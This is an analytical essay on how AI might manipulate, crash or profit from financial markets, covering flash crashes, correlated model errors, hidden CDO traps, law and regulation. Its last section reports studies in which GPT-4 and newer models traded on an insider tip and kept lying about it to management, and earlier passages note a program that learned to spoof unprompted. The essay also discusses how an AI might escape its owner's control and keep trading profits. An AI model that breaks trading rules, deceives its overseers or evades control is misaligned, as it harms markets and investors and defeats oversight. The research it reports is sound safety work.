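In practice the rehearsal would be less reliable. Investors give their models different instructions and sources, and a model that can search the web may find within seconds that the story has been denied or that no one else has reported it. Investors who use other tools could buy the shares as they fell, so the price might never reach $7. The manipulator might also be unable to repeat the scheme, because the model's developer could study the story that worked and correct the error for every investor at once.

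## Causing a crash

Most of the limits described so far work by making manipulation unprofitable. They don't deter a trader who wants to cause a crash for its own sake, and they may not deter one who earns more when markets are in disorder.

To profit from causing a crash, a trader needs a position that gains from it. Suppose a contract costs $1 million and pays $20 million if share prices end the month at least 10% lower. If the chance of such a fall is 5%, the buyer breaks even on average. A trader who could raise the chance to 10% would make an average of $1 million per contract, even though the crash would usually not happen. The total profit is limited by how many of these contracts other people will sell at that price.

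An attacker that wants a crash for the damage it would do, such as a hostile government, can accept trading losses. But selling at a loss does little harm to the market by itself. If the attacker sells shares worth $1 billion for 5% less, it loses $50 million and the buyers gain the same amount. To do lasting damage, the sales must set off something larger, such as forced selling by investors who have borrowed too much, so the attacker depends on weaknesses already in the market.

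Most of the evidence comes from accidental crashes. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The overall market hardly moved, but Knight needed a rescue within days.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. They then collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour.

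| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company starts selling $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures |
| 2:41 to 2:45 pm | The futures fall by more than 5% |
| 2:45 pm | The exchange pauses trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| 2:47 pm | The Dow Jones index of large companies reaches its low, 9.2% below the previous day's close |
| About 3:00 pm | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
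| 4:00 pm | The Dow closes 3.2% down for the day |

The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). A few shares traded for a cent.

People still disagree about the cause. A joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator emphasised the $4.1 billion sale, which a program carried out without regard to price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the futures and quickly resold them, often to one another, while other buyers withdrew. The exchange's owner, CME, replied that the fund company had accounted for less than 9% of trading while it was selling, and had sold more than half of its futures after the price began to recover.

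In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. He placed large deceptive sell orders for more than two hours that day, but switched his program off shortly before the steepest fall. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual accounts in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell.

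The fund company's sale was too small to explain the crash on its own. It amounted to about 3% of the futures traded on a typical day. By the square-root formula given earlier, a sale of that size should lower the price by roughly 0.2% if the price normally moves 1% in a day. The actual fall was about 25 times as large, so it must have depended heavily on how nervous other traders already were. Anyone hoping to cause a crash could not count on other traders being that nervous.

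The false prices lasted only minutes, leaving little time to profit from them. The $20 million contract would have paid nothing, because the market closed only about 3% down. Prosecutors put Sarao's profit that day at about $879,000, less than a millionth of the value that briefly disappeared. A brief crash is also a poor way to do damage, since companies and lenders rarely base decisions on a price that lasts ten minutes.

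### Programs that profit from stress

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how a program might cause instability without anyone asking it to. The committee looks for threats to the British financial system, though Hall was giving his own views. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined two "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades.

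One of the programs, which Hall named Val, estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. Val makes prices more accurate, so investors move their money from human traders to programs like it. As the programs compete for the same small pricing errors, they borrow more to keep up their returns. The market then works well until something happens that none of them has learned to handle. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, which nearly collapsed in 1998.

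The other program, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. If it learns that it makes the most money in unstable markets, it has an incentive to make any shock worse, and perhaps to make shocks more likely. This incentive might never show on ordinary days, so a firm could test the program for months without finding it. Hall stressed that this was a possible future, and that he saw nothing like it in markets at the time.

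In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI models might learn that they can profit from market stress, and then act to make it more likely.

The evidence for either warning is thin. The closest evidence is probably the simulation described earlier, in which planning programs learned to inflate bubbles that ended in sharp reversals. A program that learns only from experience would have few crises to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. But smaller episodes of stress are much more common, and a language model could read about past crises without trading through one.

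Regulators have become more concerned as the technology has improved. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

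Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asks in *Agents of change* (2026) whether regulators need something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to restrict or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presents this as a question for research and says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of AI agents lead them to herd.

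### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to amplify three old causes of financial crises rather than create new ones. The three are heavy borrowing, the rush for safety when trouble starts, and institutions' ignorance of one another's positions. A financial institution tries to make a profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, it tries to survive and must decide whether to sell what it can (run) or hold on (stay).

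For example, suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, having borrowed $90 million to buy them. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10 million of its own money. Bad news arrives, and the fund's losses depend on what similar funds do:

| | Other funds stay | Other funds run |
|---|---|---|
| This fund stays | $0 | $10 million |
| This fund runs | $2 million | $5 million |

A fund that runs alone loses $2 million because its own sales lower the price. If the others run too, it sells at an average of 5% below the starting price, which is better than staying and losing everything. Running is the better choice if the chance that the others run is above two in seven, or about 29%. Everyone staying and everyone running are both stable outcomes, and a small change in what the funds expect of each other can move them from one to the other.

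AI could speed up both recoveries and crises. If a shock looks minor, AI systems will buy once prices have fallen too far, so a scare that might once have lasted a week ends quickly. If the shock looks serious, each system will try to sell before the rest. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. They therefore expect calmer markets most of the time but more extreme crashes, and warn that crises could also become more frequent if regulators and central banks don't adapt.

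That speed could also rule out a traditional remedy, in which banks work together to contain a panic, as the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other New York banks to do in 1907. An AI might sell its owner's positions, and so help cause the crisis, before the banks could meet. Funds that rely on the same model or data supplier would also find it easier to predict that the others will rush to sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue from economic theory, with no simulation or data to show how much faster AI would make a crisis. Ordinary programs can already sell in milliseconds, as they did in 2010, so AI would make the most difference to decisions that people still take slowly, such as whether to withdraw a loan.

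### When many institutions use similar models

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios to test whether they make the same mistakes. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. More capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

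Similar mistakes do not average out. If each of N models has errors with variance σ² (a measure of their typical size) and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. In the study, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Ten models with independent errors would have a variance of 0.0021, but by this formula ten of the study's models would have about 0.011, and adding thousands more would barely reduce it.

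This similarity was harmless when the models had good information. In a simulated market for one asset, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared to be. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

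The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would follow bad instructions. Nobody in the simulation could check the claim and profit by buying. A false story in a real market would face such traders, as described earlier. Today's models are also considerably stronger than the ones tested.

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) looks at a more ordinary danger, in which AI advisers manage the savings of millions of people. The simulation uses share returns from 1990 to 2022 for 20 large American companies. Each client's adviser forms opinions about shares but also follows automatic rules, such as selling when prices become volatile or when the client has lost 15%.

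Kohli calculates that the advisers' opinions would be about as varied as those of two independent investors, because most users rely on the same few chatbots. These shared opinions mainly crowded clients into the same companies. They did not cause market-wide selling, because an adviser that dislikes one share usually buys another. The automatic rules did more harm by making many clients sell everything at once. Dividing clients equally among ten AI providers made no measurable difference to the worst market-wide falls. The combination of varying the rules, spreading sales over five days and capping the advisers' trading during market stress reduced those falls by 63%.

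Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 fall, already about 40% for these shares, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they had sold early and begun buying back before the bottom. The advisers in this model are sets of rules, not language models, and no rival traders step in to buy from them, so the figures could be too high. Something similar happened in October 1987, when funds following formulas for selling into a falling market helped cause a one-day fall of 23% in the Dow.

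Public records do not yet show the effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, compared American funds whose managers say they use AI with funds whose managers do not mention it. If shared AI made investors behave alike, the returns of the AI group should move together more. The estimate pointed the other way, but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In three periods of market stress, funds in the AI group did overlap slightly more in what they sold:

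| Period | Extra overlap in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1.6 percentage points | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| August 2024 | 4.1 percentage points | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 percentage points | −1.6 to 6.3 |

These differences could also be due to chance. The larger problem is that a manager's brochure does not reveal which model the firm uses, or for what. When Meng and Chen had a second AI system classify the same brochures, its classifications agreed only weakly with the first system's. The study therefore cannot confirm or rule out the danger seen in the simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no study that measured herding among agents in live markets.

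### Halts, cancelled trades and central-bank support

Stock exchanges can stop a crash by halting trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too fast, a rule that regulators introduced after the flash crash. A pause gives people time to find out whether anything has really happened, so it works best when a price has moved for no real reason.

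A trading halt does much less to stop a crash when the bad news is true. In March 2020, the 7% limit halted American trading on four days, and prices kept falling until later that month. Halts can even cause selling, because traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after they closed the market twice in four days. An attacker who wanted disruption might be satisfied with a closed market, and could try again when it reopened.

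Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a kill switch aimed at particular AI systems would be a workable response in most cases. They point out that turning off a system that many others depend on could also leave trades unfinished and make it harder to buy or sell.

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. This protected people who had sold shares for almost nothing, and took away the gains of those who had bought them. Trades at less extreme prices stood. When Knight asked for its mistaken trades to be cancelled in 2012, the exchange cancelled those in only six stocks. Cancellation can also discourage the buyers who would end a crash. A trader who buys at a very low price and sells elsewhere at a normal one will lose money if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

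Central banks can counter forced selling by lending to institutions that need cash or by buying assets themselves. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to invest were selling government bonds to raise cash, which lowered bond prices and forced further sales. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds. It bought £19.3 billion over 13 working days, which ended the spiral.

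In a crisis that lasted minutes, officials would not have time to decide on such an offer. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks announce in advance what will trigger their support. In the earlier example, suppose the central bank promises to buy once prices have fallen 4%. A fund that stays while others run now loses at most $4 million, and one that runs loses $2 million whatever the others do. Running then makes sense only if the others are more than 50% likely to run, compared with 29% before. If the funds believe the promise, they may not run, and the central bank may never have to buy.

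The same promise could encourage funds to borrow more, or to sell until the central bank steps in. It would prevent limited selling in a deliberate attack from growing into a general panic. But it would not stop the attacker from selling, and the central bank might buy the attacker's assets at a generous price.

None of these measures would repair a payment system that hackers had disabled. Breeden calls AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks her most immediate concern for financial stability, ahead of AI trading. Hacking might also suit an AI trying to damage the financial system better than trading would, since it would not require billions of dollars or a market already close to panic.

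## Whether market complexity hinders or helps an AI

Sceptics often say that markets are too complex for an AI to predict or control. They may mean any of four things, and greater intelligence would help with some more than others.

The simplest limit is that nobody can know future news. A price changes when a court rules or a drug fails its trial, and often no evidence available beforehand would have revealed the outcome. A better forecaster can learn more from the existing evidence, but even large improvements may not extend a forecast very far. If errors in an economic forecast doubled every month, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten months.

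Prices also depend on what traders expect one another to do. Economists illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best choice would be about 33. If everyone reasoned that far, the best choice would be 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average was about 37, so the winning number was about 24. A player who expected perfectly logical opponents would have picked 0 and lost. To win, a player must judge how far ahead the actual opponents think. Greater intelligence would help with this, especially for an AI that had learned from vast amounts of human writing, but it would help less once the opponents had similar AIs.

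Data on rare events are scarce. If a market has gone 40 years without a certain kind of crash, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 7%, since a market with that risk would have about a 5% chance of avoiding one for that long. An AI, however intelligent, could not narrow that range using those 40 years alone, though it could look for other evidence, such as how much investors had borrowed. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading program trained during a decades-long fall in interest rates. It might learn just to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and keep holding them after rates began to rise. A system that understood why bonds had gained would be less likely to make this mistake, but it still might not know when rates would turn.

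Profitable patterns tend to vanish once traders exploit them. A more intelligent system could find new patterns sooner, but it couldn't make the old ones profitable again.

### What it would take to solve the market

Byrne Hobart's article in Capital Gains explains that markets are hard to learn from because trading on a pattern makes it disappear, which removes the evidence a newcomer would need. Traders also have good reason to mislead one another, whereas language models learn from text whose authors were mostly trying to communicate.

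In the earlier example of a clumsy seller, rivals buy early and the price barely falls. A program trained on recent data would learn that such selling hardly affects the price, which is true only while those early buyers remain. If they ran out of money, the price would fall as it used to, and the program would have had no sign of this in its data.

Hobart describes solving the market as finding both the patterns that nobody is exploiting and those that other traders' strategies create. To find the second kind, an AI would need a model of every important trader, including each trader's holdings and debts. Some of those traders would also be modelling the AI, so they would change their strategies when it changed its own.

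This is a good argument that markets can't be completely solved, but a trader can profit without solving them. Stockfish wins at chess without having solved it, and Medallion made its fortune by being right on barely more than half of its trades. The traders in Hobart's example needed to understand only one clumsy seller.

### Maymin's argument about computing

A more mathematical argument is that finding every profitable pattern would take too much computing. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check that quickly. For example, a very large sudoku is hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. If P equalled NP, every problem with easily checked answers would also be easy to solve, in this technical sense.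 Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that profiting from past prices can be ruled out only if P equals NP. In one survey Maymin cites, only 8% of the finance professors who responded generally disagreed that the American share market is efficient in this sense. In another, only 9% of theorists thought that P equals NP, so if Maymin is right, the majority in one of the two fields must be wrong.

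The argument starts with strategies for buying a share based on its recent rises and falls. Ten days of rises and falls can form 1,024 patterns, and a strategy can buy or not buy after each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible strategies, far too many to test. But Maymin shows that a trader dealing in only one company's shares doesn't need to test them all. For each pattern, the trader can add up the price changes that followed it in the past, then buy only after patterns that led to gains overall.

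The difficulty comes when there are several shares and a limited budget. Suppose a trader has $100 and past patterns predict these gains:

| Share | Price | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $12 |
| B | $50 | $9 |
| C | $50 | $9 |

A offers the best return, but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others, so the trader makes $12. Buying B and C instead would make $18. Choosing the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks what to pack when space is limited. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Each additional share doubles the number of combinations, so 50 shares give more than a quadrillion. Maymin concludes that if P does not equal NP, traders cannot check every strategy, and some profitable ones will remain.

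The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing shares to pricing them. The trader in the example already knows all three shares are cheap. If that trader buys B and C, somebody else can buy A, and all three prices rise. Known methods can also quickly find a combination within 1% of the best. Maymin replies that approximations matter little in finance because even one missed strategy could be very valuable, but a trader within 1% of the best result hasn't missed much.

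Maymin also has to assume that traders look further back as price records grow, because otherwise the number of patterns would stop growing. One suggestion is that they look back over a twentieth of the record. With 1,000 days of prices, each pattern would be 50 days long, and more than a quadrillion patterns would be possible. The trader would have only 950 examples to learn from, almost all of them different, and so would run out of data long before running out of computing power.

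In the other half of the proof, Maymin argues that an efficient market could solve any problem in NP. He turns a logic puzzle into a set of linked orders, such as "buy A, buy B or sell C, and cancel the other two as soon as one trades". If there were a profitable way to fill all the orders, an efficient market would find it and so solve the puzzle. Maymin acknowledges that exchanges did not offer such orders across different shares. Even if they did, traders would leave a puzzle unsolved when the computing cost more than the profit. The proof therefore applies only to a definition of efficiency that ignores the cost of computing.

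Maymin's evidence is also weak. If his argument is right, undiscovered patterns should have become more profitable as price records grew. A strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers earned more in each of three successive periods between 1927 and 1989, but much else about markets changed over those years.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not rule out an AI making money. No AI could find every pattern, but there would always be some that nobody had found, and a system with more computing power would probably find more of them.

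Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, argues that computing power also helps companies collude. Cartel members must work out whether a rival has cheated or demand has changed, which can be very hard when there are many products. Companies with better AI would then gain by making their products and prices too complicated for weaker rivals to follow. But Maymin concedes that simple rules, such as matching the leader's price, might sustain some collusion without hard computing. In calm markets, the trading programs described earlier learned to punish cheating just by watching the last price.

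### Hiding bad loans in a complex product

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a clearer case of complexity helping one side. It shows how a seller could hide bad assets in derivatives so well that no buyer with realistic computing power would find them. The method relies on some puzzles being much easier to make than to solve. For example, it is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two numbers from the result takes much longer. If the result had 1,000 digits, no ordinary computer could find the two numbers in any practical time.

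The derivatives are collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors out of the repayments on a bundle of loans. Suppose a bank has 10,000 mortgages, each of which repays $1 million or, with a 10% chance, nothing. The bank divides them into 100 CDOs of 100 mortgages each. In the simplest version, a CDO pays investors $80 million if no more than 20 of its mortgages default, and nothing otherwise. The bank keeps the rest. On average, ten mortgages in each CDO will default, so investors should almost always get their money.

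Now suppose the bank knows that 200 of the mortgages are certain to default. If it spreads them evenly, they do little harm, because each CDO contains only two. But the bank could put 20 of them into each of ten CDOs. One more default in any of those ten would then make it fail. The table shows how much investors across all 100 CDOs should expect to lose. The last column covers a more common version, in which investors lose only the amount by which repayments fall short of $80 million.

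| Where the 200 bad mortgages are | Loss if CDOs pay all or nothing | Loss if CDOs pay what they can |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | $6 million | $0.1 million |
| Two in every CDO | $29 million | $0.6 million |
| Twenty in each of ten CDOs | $806 million | $80 million |

Moving mortgages between CDOs doesn't change how much borrowers repay, so every extra dollar investors lose goes to the bank. With all-or-nothing CDOs, investors lose far more than the $180 million that borrowers would have repaid, on average, on 200 ordinary mortgages.

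Investors can see what is in each CDO. Suppose the mortgages fall into 1,000 classes of ten, based on the borrowers' location and credit score, and investors know that 20 classes are bad but not which ones. They could look for 20 classes that appear together suspiciously often, but there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20.

In an example this small, they would have a shortcut. The bad classes all appear in the same ten CDOs, so comparing classes two at a time would reveal them. A bank with thousands of CDOs could arrange the bad mortgages more loosely, so that no pair of classes looked suspicious. Arora and colleagues show that, under the following assumptions, no practical method could then distinguish the rigged CDOs from ones assembled at random:

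- The bank knows which classes are bad, while investors know only roughly how many there might be.
- The bank sells many CDOs and decides which mortgages go into each.
- Mortgages in different classes default independently of one another.
- No practical algorithm can find a hidden group of unusually well-connected points in a large random network. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because the problem has to be hard in typical cases and not just in the worst ones.

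Hiding the trap also makes it less profitable. In the version where CDOs pay what they can, honest mixing costs investors roughly 1/C of the value of the bad classes, where C is the number of mortgages in each class, and a well-hidden trap costs them roughly 1/√C. With 100 mortgages in each class, the losses are about 1% and 10%.

The fourth assumption is unproved, and Arora and colleagues say that any better algorithm, which an AI might find, would reduce the losses a seller could hide. In a comment on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Keith Irwin objected that real CDOs might be small enough to check, and that a buyer might need only an approximate price. Boaz Barak, one of Arora's co-authors, agreed that they had not studied real derivatives in detail, but added that buyers in practice rely on random simulations,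 which would not detect losses hidden this way.

If the assumptions hold, the advantage goes to whoever builds the product, even if the buyer is more intelligent. A human bank could set a trap that a superintelligent investor could not find. To set one itself, an AI would need buyers willing to trust it as a seller and private information about the loans.

Buyers can also protect themselves without working out where sellers have placed bad assets. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that if sellers must assemble derivatives using a certain type of design, the placement of bad assets barely affects the derivatives' value. Investors could instead insist on choosing the mortgages for each CDO at random.

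Sellers have taken advantage of buyers without using difficult mathematics. A shorter version of the paper, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describes a case the SEC brought in 2010 over a CDO named Abacus. The SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs let a hedge fund help choose the mortgages Abacus depended on, even though the fund was betting against mortgages. Two banks that didn't know this lost almost $1 billion within months. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the case.

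### When only one side understands the other

In Brunnermeier's idea of asymmetric understanding, AI agents can anticipate humans but not the reverse. The idea concerns traders rather than products, and it goes beyond ordinary unequal information, where one trader lacks a fact that another has but would understand it if told.

Brunnermeier's main example is a move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Once experts worked out the reason for the move, the asymmetry disappeared. An AI trader would likewise keep this advantage only until people, or their own AIs, worked out what it was doing.

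Brunnermeier is particularly worried about central banks. An AI can study decades of a central bank's speeches and decisions, while the bank may be unable to interpret the AI's trades. AI traders might learn what makes a central bank rescue a market, then take on debts that would make a collapse too dangerous to allow. Officials might realise only afterwards that the traders had left them no choice but to rescue the market.

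Brunnermeier proposes several remedies and acknowledges that most have drawbacks:

| Remedy | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate markets for slow, simple trades and fast AI trading | People can still trade if AI trading breaks down | Markets are less efficient in normal times |
| Simple, strict rules | AI traders find fewer loopholes | The rules restrict harmless risks as well as dangerous ones |
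| Some random central-bank decisions, within announced limits | AI traders cannot predict them | Investors lose some of the certainty that clear communication gives them |
| Human approval for large trades | A person is responsible for each one | People may approve trades they don't understand |
| More capable AI for regulators than for the public | Regulators can check what AI products do | Regulators do not yet have such systems |

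Rajan responded at the same conference in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asking whether the contest would be between humans and AI or between humans with AI on both sides. Rajan also pointed out that finance already has safeguards, such as collateral and limits on borrowing, against traders whom nobody understands. A lender who requires $20 of a trader's own money for every $100 position is protected against losses of up to 20%, whatever the reason for the trade.

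Rajan doubts that AI systems would all behave alike, and differences between them would make it harder for them to coordinate. To illustrate this, Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This is much weaker evidence than the simulations described earlier, in which more capable models made more similar trading mistakes.

Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the meeting were more concerned with AI's near-term effects. Brunnermeier's argument is a scenario without a measured example from financial markets, and its strength depends on one side having much better AI than the other. An AI seeking money would benefit most from such a lead when trading against people who don't use AI.

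### Long plans and single trades

Complexity is a much greater obstacle to a long plan than to a single trade. Suppose an AI can predict each step of a plan with 90% accuracy, and the plan fails if any prediction is wrong. A one-step plan would work 90% of the time, a 10-step plan 35%, and a 20-step plan 12%. To trap a central bank, an AI would have to predict how rivals would respond to its borrowing, when a shock would come, how far prices would fall and what officials would do. Revising the plan along the way might improve its odds, but each revision could require more trades and cause more price impact.

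Precise control is difficult for the same reason. An AI could not be sure whether a large sale would lower a price by 1% or start a crash like the flash crash of 2010.

Exploiting one badly understood product requires much less than predicting share prices a year ahead. An AI that found an error in how investors priced a certain kind of CDO would only need to be right about that product and find someone to trade with who was wrong about it. A single predictable trader, such as a fund that always sells in the same way, offers a similar opportunity. The profit would still depend on how much those people were willing to trade and how soon they noticed their losses and stopped.

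## Surveillance, law and keeping the money

An AI that profits from a trade initially has only a balance in an account that someone else runs. To spend the money, the AI must get it out before a broker, a bank or a court blocks the withdrawal.

A program has no legal identity, so it cannot open a brokerage account in its own name. Brokers must check who their customers are, and they generally ask which people own and control a company that wants an account. An AI would need a willing person, a company with a human director, or a stolen identity. Even then, other people could interrupt the scheme at every later step:

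| Step | Who can notice a problem | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Broker | Refuse the customer |
| Posting collateral | Broker, bank | Ask where the money came from |
| Trading | Broker, exchange | Block orders, cancel trades, alert a regulator |
| Withdrawing the profit | Broker, bank, court | Delay the payment or freeze the account |
| Afterwards | Regulator, prosecutor | Recover the profit, seek fines, bring charges |

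Regulators can freeze suspicious trading profits very quickly. In February 2013, somebody spent about $90,000 on call options on the food company Heinz. The next day, two investment firms announced that they were buying Heinz, and the options' value rose to about $1.8 million. One day after the announcement, the SEC obtained a court order freezing the account, which was in Switzerland and belonged to a Cayman Islands company. The SEC did not yet know who had made the trade. It later traced the trade to two Brazilian brothers, who, with the company, paid almost $5 million to settle the case. The case involved suspected insider trading, but a manipulator's profits are just as easy to freeze. Regulators can also hold the money before the dispute is resolved, as SEBI did with Jane Street.

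A human or corporate front would get an AI past the identity check but would not change the pattern of its trades. The front would also involve someone who could inform on the AI, keep the money, or go to prison. An established trading firm would be better cover because its large orders would not look unusual, but the profits would belong to the firm.

A program cannot be imprisoned, and a fine can take only the assets it controls. For an AI acting alone, the size of the penalty therefore matters less than how quickly its assets can be frozen and how many schemes it needs. By the earlier estimate, making $1 billion from small companies would take about a thousand manipulations. If each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of completing all of them unnoticed would be about one in 23,000.

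### How the law defines manipulation

American securities law prohibits conduct intended to create an artificial price or a false appearance of trading (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, has an anti-fraud rule that covers reckless as well as intentional deception.

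EU law relies less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can penalise trades or orders that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, without proving that the trader meant to mislead anyone. A trader has a defence if it shows that it had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator accepts. EU countries must also make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional.

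Intent matters because a manipulator's order can look exactly like an honest investor's. Prosecutors often find evidence of intent in how a trader designed a program. Michael Coscia was the first person an American jury convicted of spoofing. The programmer he had hired to automate his trading testified that Coscia wanted large orders to act as decoys. But in 2019, the case against a programmer who had written software for Navinder Sarao failed. The programmer's lawyers argued that he had not known how Sarao would use it.

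Prosecutors must also show that the price was false, meaning that it did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) says they often struggle to prove this, especially when the effect on prices is brief or when the trader only traded and made no false statement. It describes the case of Mark Johnson, who ran currency trading at a large bank. The bank had agreed to sell pounds to a client at a benchmark exchange rate, and it bought 1.2 billion pounds in the six minutes before that rate was set. It made about $7 million. A jury convicted Johnson of fraud in 2017. After he had served his sentence, an appeals court overturned the conviction because the Supreme Court had rejected the legal theory behind it.

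### Programs that have no intent

Byrd's program shows the gap in American law because it learned to spoof without being told to, so a prosecutor would have no instructions like Coscia's to show a jury. The owner might still be reckless, for example if they kept running the program after seeing it cancel its large orders whenever it sold. An EU regulator could act on the false signals alone.

Lawyers have proposed several ways to close the gap. In 2018, Yavar Bathaee suggested that when an owner is less able to understand and supervise a program, courts should require less proof that the owner intended a particular result and give more weight to whether using the program was careless. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 for objective standards, under which courts could treat an AI as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, or hold the people who build and use it to a standard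 of reasonable care.

These proposals would give trading firms a reason to monitor what their programs learn, but they might also punish a firm whose program moved prices for an innocent reason. They all require a person or company that can be held responsible. If an AI had escaped its owner's control, a court could freeze its accounts but might find nobody to hold liable for its trades.

### GPT-4 and the merger tip

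In 2023, the British AI safety group Apollo Research showed that a language model could break trading rules without being asked to, and then lie about it. The model was GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable at the time, and it was managing a simulated portfolio. *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (Schneier, 2023) describes how the researchers put it under pressure. A manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. The model then searched for promising low- or medium-risk trades and found none, and a colleague predicted that the market would fall.

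Another employee then passed on a tip about an upcoming merger and pointed out that management would not approve of using it. According to The Blaze, GPT-4 at first judged the trade too risky, then decided that doing nothing was riskier. It bought the shares and, when asked, denied having used the tip. Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo wanted to develop tests to catch such deception before companies released a model.

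GPT-4 is long out of date. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scenario on seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, whose weights anyone can download. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of three in which one gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one made the decision and reported to management. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. The study varied the instructions and the type of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination.

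| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on it, hid this, and kept lying when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

After making the trade, single agents kept up the lie about 88% of the time and teams about 91%. Working in a team made the models much more likely to trade on the tip, but only slightly more likely to lie about it afterwards. Teams were worst when the firm's survival was at stake, lying persistently in 87% of runs.

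Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and the teams' rate of trading on the tip fell from 68% to 37%. In further training, a smaller, more honest model corrected each larger model's own answers word by word. This cut persistent lying from 80% to 3% among teams told to behave ethically while the firm's survival was at stake.

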